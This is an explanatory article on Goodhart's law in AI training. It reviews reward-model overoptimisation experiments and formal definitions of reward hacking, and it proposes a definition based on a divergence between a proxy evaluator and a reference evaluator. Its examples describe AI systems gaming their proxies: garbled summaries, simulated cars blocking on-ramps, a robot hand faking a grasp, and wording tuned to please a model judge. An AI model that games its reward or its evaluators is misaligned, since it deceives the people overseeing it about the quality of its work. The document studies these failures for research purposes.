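# Goodhart failure defined as divergence between weaker and stronger evaluators

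## What is Goodhart's law, and why does it seem to need a true objective?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start optimising it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Most discussions of the law concern human institutions, such as schools that chase exam results, but it also describes a common failure in training artificial intelligence. Developers train a model to earn a high score from an automatic grader, and past a certain point the model's answers get worse even though the score keeps going up.

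"Worse" is difficult to establish because researchers can see the grader's score but not how good the answers really are. Those who want to show the failure therefore use a second grader they trust more and watch the two scores diverge. This leaves it unclear whether Goodhart's law is about a gap between a score and what people actually want, or merely a gap between two scores.

### From the money supply to test scores

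Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled how the idea arose. Around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship between how much money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop direct controls on lending and rely on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred to watch, though it survived for a narrower one. Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's chosen indicator. Goodhart turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, writing that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

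That footnote concerns published statistics that used to move together and then did not, and it doesn't refer to a true goal. The familiar wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The word "good" changes the claim, because there has to be something that a good measure measures well.

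Education is the standard everyday example, and the case of Texas in the 1990s is well documented. Students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and officials judged teachers and principals partly by the results. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the state results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students and carries no rewards or penalties for their schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of students. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, roughly the same as in the rest of the country.

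Some of the improvement was probably real. Fourth-grade maths scores in Texas also rose on NAEP, by more than the national average, but they rose much more on the state test. Klein and colleagues did not establish what caused the difference, but they thought coaching was a plausible explanation. Texas released its questions every year, and the next year's questions were much like them, so a school could drill students on the question types without teaching them to read better.

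The state test, NAEP, and whether children can read are three different things, though the last two are easy to confuse. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz made the distinction when discussing a similar case in Kentucky, where state reading scores rose sharply from 1992 to 1994 while NAEP scores slipped. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that, as a parent, "what you care about is whether your kids can read", and then concluded from the NAEP results that the state gains were "bogus". That conclusion assumes that NAEP tracks reading ability better than the state test does.

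The premise is reasonable, because a national panel of experts decides what NAEP should cover and teachers have little reason to coach for it. Klein and colleagues reported that NAEP was generally recognised as the "gold standard", but called it imperfect because students may not try hard on a test that does not count. They also quoted the measurement specialist Robert Linn's warning that "divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". When they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, school averages on those tests correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.88, but had almost no relationship with averages on the state maths test. This suggests that the state test was the outlier, although Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 unrepresentative schools.

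Other researchers leave reading ability out of the definition. Brian Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, describes test score inflation as gains on high-stakes exams outpacing gains on low-stakes ones, which requires comparing only the two tests. The pattern persists in milder form in recent data. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state trends between 2009 and 2024 exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They also found that NAEP's own two-year trends are noisy, with a reliability of only 0.45. In some cases, an estimate built from state scores came closer than the observed NAEP trend to the "true" NAEP trend, meaning the one NAEP would show without sampling error. Even this "true" trend is defined in terms of NAEP.

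### The proxy and the true objective

AI researchers would call the state test a proxy, a stand-in that people optimise because it is easier to measure than what they want. What they want is the true objective, which is supposed to exist independently of any test or judge. The usual statement of Goodhart's law compares the two. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a proxy that at first correlates with the true objective, so optimising the proxy improves both. Then the correlation breaks down, and further optimisation makes things worse by the standard of the true objective. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

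A small example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this can happen. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and that the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither quantity can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises happiness alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, with a true value of 6, they can at first raise happiness by using spare resources. After that, every further gain in happiness reduces beauty. They end with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. The best available outcome was about 6.64, with x and y equal.

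The damage depends on the starting point. If the same person had started at x = 2 and y = 2, the true value would have risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25. We can tell the harmful case from the harmless one only because Neth specified the true value at the outset. The numbers can be rescaled without affecting Neth's argument, but the model still requires a fact about which situations are better than others.

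Work on language models uses the same framing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" for each answer as its true reward minus its proxy reward. It describes the true reward as "unobserved", so the gap can't be calculated directly.

### Training language models on feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, and this alone does not make it good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large model at this stage continued a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with unrelated text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

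Lambert describes the basic remedy in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose the better of alternative answers to the same question, and use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. In the standard method, the reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. That probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent with a one-point lead, and about 88 per cent with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

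Developers use reward models because, as OpenAI explains in a post on Goodhart's law, people have to check an answer carefully to judge how helpful or accurate it is, and a learned prediction of their verdict is much cheaper. But the language model is then trained to score well on the prediction, not on the verdict itself. Scores today also come from sources other than human preference comparisons. Lambert describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, in which the reward comes from verification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts such checking programs as proxies too, along with labels from people and from other AI models. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks AI outputs, whether a reward model, a test suite, a language model acting as judge, a person or a panel. The proxy evaluator is the one whose score the developers optimise.

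Reinforcement learning changes the language model. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against the same evaluator, and it leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers to a question, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, where a model answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

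### How much optimisation?

If too much optimisation is the problem, researchers need to measure how much they applied. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. The calculation divides an answer's probability under the optimised model by its probability under the original, then takes the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the optimised model's answers, measured in nats. A divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. Optimisation that keeps only the top 1 per cent of the original model's answers gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

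For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, as long as the model almost never gives the same answer twice. This is about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 3.2 for best-of-64. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, best-of-n suits only light optimisation. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take around 60,000 answers per question.

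KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, regardless of direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), found that for the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimization than best-of-n. They concluded that KL divergence is inadequate for comparing methods. Within a single method, researchers can still use it as the horizontal axis when plotting the proxy score and whatever they treat as the true score.

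### Four mechanisms, all with a goal in them

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which a metric and a goal can come apart into four:

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into unusual territory, where the relationship that held between metric and goal in ordinary cases no longer holds.
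- Causal: whoever is optimising intervenes in a way that changes how the metric relates to the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the choice of metric, like the people in the (possibly legendary) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these and also the hardest to escape, since every inexact metric has some error. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average on the metric will, on average, be two points above average on the goal.

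Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal. Their formal model assigns a goal value to every possible state of the world, but assumes that the person in charge knows too little to act on those values and has to use the proxy instead. This is a sensible way to explain why the failure happens, but it is harder to use for detecting the failure, because the definition refers to a quantity that the person is assumed not to have.

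### What experiments use instead

Plotting a best-of-n curve has the same problem. In the efficient method described in OpenAI's post, one draws a set of answers, considers every possible batch of n from it, finds the answer in each batch that the proxy ranks highest, and averages the true objective over those winners. This requires a true-objective value for every answer in the set. The post assumes these values are available, to keep the mathematics clean, but says that in practice even human preferences "can fail to measure what we really care about".

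In a real experiment, a reference evaluator has to supply those values. Researchers use it to check the result and do not optimise against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model, and *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, points out that their "ground truth" was therefore itself a model standing in for human labels. Descriptions of the work often overlook this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with a chart on which "true preference" eventually levels off or falls, and then reports the finding as a fall in performance under "a stronger or gold-standard reward model". Replacing the gold model with people would bring the experiment closer to what developers care about, but people are evaluators too, and they make mistakes.

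If every demonstration of Goodhart's law compares one evaluator with another, could that comparison be the definition? Charlie Steiner's blog post *Goodhart* suggests something close to this under the name "Relative Goodhart", which compares inferred values only with other inferred values, not with true values. Another question is what the strongest evaluator available can be checked against. Klein and colleagues could check the Texas test against NAEP, but they had nothing better to check NAEP against.

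## What did the overoptimization experiments treat as the truth?

The experiment was first run with human labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning against a reward model that predicted which summaries hired labelers would choose. The reward model had learned from a limited set of comparisons, so the researchers wanted to know how far they could optimise against it before its scores became useless.

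To find out, the researchers trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each training run penalised the summariser for moving away from the original model, and the researchers varied the strength of optimisation by varying this penalty. Labelers then compared the output with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

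Labelers thought light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. One of the overoptimised models had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two models behind the main results. In one example, the post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a crude demand for a change of policy.

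Anyone can see that this is a bad summary. The choice of reference evaluator matters more near the peak of the curve, where a developer has to decide when to stop. In the training data, labelers who compared the same two summaries agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgment as the final authority. They set out to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They trained the labelers on shared examples and kept those who agreed with them often enough. On one set of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

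So the reward model stood in for the labelers, whose judgments stood in for the researchers' own. The labelers' judgments can also fail to match what they stand in for. In an earlier project by some of the same people, the labelers rated the final summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

Human-written summaries can also be a poor standard. The field had often graded summarisers with ROUGE, an automatic score based on overlap with a human-written text, and for news articles that text came from the highlights on news sites. On average, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights. The researchers examined 20 comparisons with a large difference and found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Many of the highlights had been meant for readers who had already seen the headline.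 These problems were found only because somebody checked the highlights against a more careful evaluator.

### A model in place of the labelers

Mapping the whole curve with human judgments would be very expensive. Collecting the Reddit comparisons, which were mainly for training, took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, the differences of interest are small, and fitting a law requires measurements at many points. When people prefer one model's answers about half the time, measuring one point on one curve with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 independent comparisons.

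Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the labelers with a model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make language models follow written instructions. They called it the gold model and defined its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They used 90,000 for training and the rest for testing.

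They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and measured the gold scores of the results. Computing a gold score takes little time, so they could take as many measurements as they liked. They shifted the scores so that the unoptimised model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

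As with the human labelers, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that labelers judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality once both methods had reached the same average proxy score, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. In the synthetic version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that proxy and gold scores were related in a broadly similar way for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. These similarities are some evidence that the gold model behaves like the people it replaced, at least in the overall shape of the curve.

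### The two laws and their peaks

Having so many measurements allowed them to fit formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold score. For best-of-n sampling they found

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas the α term is the benefit of optimising and the β term is what eventually destroys it.

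R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The gain falls to zero where the bracket in each formula equals zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
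| Gain gone at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(The caption to the paper's chart of predicted best scores gives α/2β, but this is the position of the peak and not its height.)

As an illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 6 answers (d = 1) already gives a score of 0.75. Past the peak, the score falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, which takes about 22,000 answers per question, and to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Because these numbers grow so quickly, a developer using best-of-n on this curve would stop long before losing the whole gain.

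Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because a developer can keep training. The coefficients for one method can't be used for the other. Using the same α and β in the second formula would put the peak at about 400 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-n law and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning law, so the decline is more gradual with reinforcement learning.

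The best-of-n law passed a fairly demanding test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the prediction well. The slope of the reinforcement learning law becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so that law can't be right very close to the starting point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but it made the predictions at larger distances substantially worse.

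Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning a single α fitted proxies of every size, so with a larger proxy the gold score did not rise faster at the start, but it declined later. More training data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

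Gao, Schulman and Hilton connected the two terms to Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Regressional Goodhart can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. It cannot explain why the gold score later falls, at least if the gold scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, because a higher proxy score then still means a higher gold score on average. They mainly attributed the fall to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

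### The gold model cannot be wrong

In these experiments, the gold model's score is correct by definition, and the proxy learned from labels that the gold model produced. Any disagreement between the two can therefore only mean that the proxy failed to copy the gold model.

Using a gold model instead of human labelers makes overoptimization easier to study. A drop in human approval could partly reflect tired labelers, changing standards or chance. The gold model always gives the same answer the same score, so a drop in its average score is a drop in exactly the quantity that the proxy was meant to predict.

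The drawback is that the gold model's faults become part of the truth. If it overrates long answers, the proxies will learn to overrate them too, optimisation will make the answers longer, and the result will count as an improvement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complicated for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a large gold model reproduces that difficulty for a small proxy. On this account, the extra size makes the gold model hard to imitate. A 6-billion-parameter gold model may also be a better judge than a 3-million-parameter proxy, but the experiment does not test whether the extra size makes the gold model right.

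The appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", the usual solution, which the gold model scored at 0.48. Given 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, so under the rules of the experiment the pothole is the better answer and the extra optimisation succeeded. Gao, Schulman and Hilton included the riddle to show that scores on individual questions are much less regular than the averages, and one odd score is weak evidence about the gold model in general. Still, a person can see that something has gone wrong here, which cannot be detected from the gold score.

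### Two gaps

The riddle involves a different failure from the one that the two laws describe. The laws concern the gap between the proxy and the gold model, or the proxy–gold gap. The pothole exposes a gap between the gold model and what people want from an answer, which can be called the gold–intent gap. If all three could be put on one scale, the proxy's total error would be the sum of the two:

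proxy − intent = (proxy − gold) + (gold − intent)

An experiment with a gold model measures the first bracket and has no access to the second.

The second bracket would matter less if it stayed constant, because a gold model that overrated every answer by the same amount would still peak in the right place. It matters more if it grows with optimisation. Suppose that, on the illustrative curve R = d(1 − 0.25d), the gold model overrates optimised answers by 0.25 for each unit of d. The value to people is then d(0.75 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 1.5, or about the best of 25 answers. A team that relied on the gold score would continue to the best of 148, and between those two points the answers would get worse while the gold score rose.

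The gold model could also err in the other direction, by giving answers lower scores for a harmless quirk that optimisation happens to encourage. The gold score would then fall without any loss that people cared about. In either case, a developer can use the gold peak to decide when to stop only if the gap between the gold score and what people intended stays roughly stable along the curve.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their work is that its set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels that define the truth and "the actual human intent". Some causes of this mismatch are mundane, as when labelers choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Other causes are more philosophical, such as the difficulty of saying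 what people want when their judgements are inconsistent. They also warn that results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to real ones, partly because reward models' scores tend to be correlated with one another.

If human labelers were used again instead of the gold model, the second gap would be between their choices and what anyone wants. Lambert notes that chatbot training assumes that what labelers reward in a controlled setting mirrors what users will want later. In the Reddit project, the researchers could measure part of this gap by comparing the labelers' choices with their own.

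Stiennon and colleagues were comfortable using their own judgement as the standard because they considered it fairly straightforward to say what makes a good summary. For tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote that researchers' labels would probably not be an appropriate gold standard, and that members of the affected groups should help to define good behaviour. An experiment with human labelers can therefore show that optimisation has produced answers which those labelers, following those instructions, like less, but showing that the answers are worse requires a further argument.

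### GPT-4 as the gold standard

Later experiments plotted the same kind of curves but used a different reference evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied training methods that use no separate reward model. These methods train the language model directly on preference comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers tested three of them on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, using about 92,000 of the human comparisons from the Reddit summarisation project.

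To check the results, the researchers showed GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, the trained model's summary of a post next to the one in the dataset, and recorded how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's. This win rate took the place of the gold score. For all three methods it rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, though it fell noticeably less for one method than for the others. Many training runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

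Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the earlier law for reinforcement learning to the win rates. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, which they found somewhat surprising. But a quadratic curve in d did about equally well, and the best-of-n law is a quadratic in d. The win rates therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, roughly as in the earlier work, but they don't show which law fits better. They are also fairly noisy. Each comes from 256 posts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three percentage points.

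GPT-4 differs from the 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold standard because it did not produce the training labels. People chose the preferred summaries, and GPT-4 only evaluated the outcome. A falling win rate therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have drifted away from what the labelers wanted, which is the failure that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Or it may have learned the labelers' preferences faithfully, and GPT-4 may judge summaries by different standards. If labelers liked detailed summaries more than GPT-4 does, a model could steadily get better at pleasing labelers while its win rate with GPT-4 fell.

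The same independence has an advantage. If the labelers systematically missed a certain kind of factual error, a gold model that generated the labels could never expose the fault, because the experiment would treat it as part of the truth. An outside judge might catch it, but that depends on the judge, and model judges have biases of their own. Rafailov and colleagues shuffled the order of the two summaries to counter one of these biases, and they accurately described the win rate as "a proxy for gold reward".

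In the earlier experiments, the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. These methods do without a reward model, so there is no separate proxy score, and Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. One can calculate an implicit reward from how much training has changed the probability of an answer, but for two of the three methods, how accurately this reward picked out the preferred summaries had little or no connection with the win rate. The experiment shows that the summaries got worse with further training, according to GPT-4. Calling this Goodhart's law requires a view about which measure the training had turned into a target.

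### A 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to the synthetic design with much larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also varied this number but had not found a clean law for it.

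Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two ceilings follow. If the optimised model may move at most K nats from its starting point, its average gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), however good its information is. The second ceiling comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and nobody can use them to find anything better than the best of those. The expected maximum of 2M draws is at most σ√(2 log(2M)) above the average, so this ceiling rises very slowly with M.

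The lower ceiling sets the limit, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). (The full version includes a factor for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given question.) The practical advice is to increase K in proportion to log M, so doubling the KL budget K means squaring the number of comparisons M. The law describes the best score that a given amount of data can support, so it levels off, whereas the earlier laws turn downwards.

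To test it, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any value of n. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, and one based on M explained 57 per cent. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant for this proxy, but it was for the two larger proxies when the labels followed the gold scores exactly. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was only slightly looser. M grew 500-fold across the experiment, while the square root of log M grew by about 40 per cent.

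Because the gold model is more than 17 times the size of the largest proxy, the experiment more convincingly imitates the real situation, in which labelers' preferences are far richer than the reward model can represent. The experiment also shows that the broad pattern does not depend on OpenAI's 2022 models. But the result is no closer to human intent, because the Nemotron model's scores are again true by definition. A model supplied every label, although Aouad and colleagues describe their design as "a real-world annotation setup".

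The law is also difficult to apply because the researchers located each peak using the gold scores. The gains they report therefore require knowing exactly when to stop. A developer who has only the proxy's scores sees a curve that keeps rising and has to find the stopping point another way. With human preferences as the standard, finding it would mean paying for the labels that the synthetic design was meant to avoid, and Aouad and colleagues leave that test to future work.

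## Can Goodhart failure be defined without a true objective?

Formal definitions of Goodhart failure nearly always begin with two reward functions, a proxy and the true one. A reward function assigns a number to what an AI system does. The definitions compare policies by their average reward, where a policy is the system's way of acting (for a language model, the probability of each possible answer). The definitions differ in how much one has to know about the true reward, which determines whether a reference evaluator could replace it.

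### Definitions that use the true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, meaning poor results from optimising an imperfect reward. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable if the set of possible policies contains some π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

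where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under R₁ and R₂. Switching from π to π′ is then an improvement according to R₁ and a step backwards according to R₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any gain on this proxy adds at least one true point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one, so the true reward never falls when the proxy reward rises. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms.

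Even the better proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If the robot instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns 0.5 on both, so the proxy rises while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

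Hackability is a symmetric relation between any two reward functions, so neither this definition nor the proof requires one of them to be the "true" reward. Skalse and colleagues called the symmetry counter-intuitive, since they had set out to study proxies and true rewards, and they considered it the main reason why their definition is arguably too strict. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable, even though optimising the proxy is unlikely to find that policy, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is, in their example, very unlikely to solve climate change.

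*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the true reward to define both proxies and reward hacking. Both definitions also depend on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Without the correlation requirement, optimising the negative of the true reward would count as hacking, although nobody would call that a proxy.

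In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The two rise together in ordinary driving. When the researchers optimised average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

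*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures the fall from the best point reached during optimisation. The researchers rescaled both rewards so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best possible scored 1. They then trained policies π_λ on the proxy at optimisation pressures λ from 0 to 1, and defined the normalised drop height as

max J₀(π_λ) − J₀(π₁)

where J₀ is the true reward and the maximum is over all values of λ. They found a drop in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and trees.

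This can give a different result from the comparison with a base policy. On the illustrative best-of-n curve R = d(1 − 0.25d), if a developer stops at d = 3, R is 0.25 below its peak (before any rescaling) but still higher than for the starting model, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the policy that maximises the true reward. They describe the true reward as "unobservable", and their method learns a correction to the proxy from choices between pairs of behaviours. The true reward can therefore influence the method only through an evaluator's choices. In their experiments, a formula, not people, made those choices.

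| Definition | What counts as failure | What one must know about the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | The proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders | How it ranks policies |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The optimised policy does worse than the base policy | Its values under the base policy and the optimised one |
| *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* | The final policy does worse than the best one along the way | Its values along the way, and the lowest and highest possible |
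| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | The proxy's best policy does worse than the best possible policy | Its value for the best possible policy |

### The relative definition

If a reference evaluator has to supply the last column, it can easily score the base policy, the optimised policy and everything in between. Laidlaw and colleagues did this when they tested their definition on language models, using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising against the smaller model without restraint lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16.

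The best possible score is harder to get, because finding it means optimising against the reference evaluator, which then stops being an independent check. In their other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They did not try this with the language model because they found that the larger reward model "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". A relative definition therefore has to measure failure from the starting point, or from some other point that the optimisation reached.

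Such a definition can be built in four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks, a starting policy π₀, a proxy evaluator A and a reference evaluator B. Let A(π) and B(π) be the average scores they give to a policy's outputs.
2. Check that the scores from A and B have a positive correlation over the starting policy's outputs.
3. Optimise against A alone, and save the policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on as the optimisation increases.
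4. Have both evaluators score an earlier policy π_s and a later policy π_t.

The strong form of Goodhart failure is that A's score rises while B's falls:

A(π_t) > A(π_s) and B(π_t) < B(π_s)

The weak form is that A's lead over B grows:

A(π_t) − B(π_t) > A(π_s) − B(π_s)

The correlation check does the same work as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, by excluding evaluators that were never plausible stand-ins for B.

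Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, comes close to the strong form. Wahi calls the true reward "an idealization". If the proxy score rises between two steps while independently assessed performance falls, Wahi treats that as a signal of overoptimization. Wahi argues that researchers should state what their independent assessment measures and not treat it as an oracle.

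Wahi also points out that this signal misses some failures. In one case, a revised prompt that used a model judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was the independent measure, did not change, so only the weak form covers this case.

The school test results also show both forms. Kentucky's reading scores rose on the state test but slipped on NAEP, which is the strong form. Texas's reading scores rose on both tests but by much more on the state one, which is the weak form. Brian Jacob's definition of test score inflation is equivalent to the weak form.

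### Why the definition needs optimisation

Without the third step, any disagreement would count. The labelers who compared Reddit summaries disagreed with each other 28 per cent of the time, and nobody would call each of those disagreements a Goodhart failure. The theorem about hackable pairs shows that, given a wide enough choice of policies, almost any two evaluators that are not equivalent will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so a definition based on disagreement alone would apply to nearly everything. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

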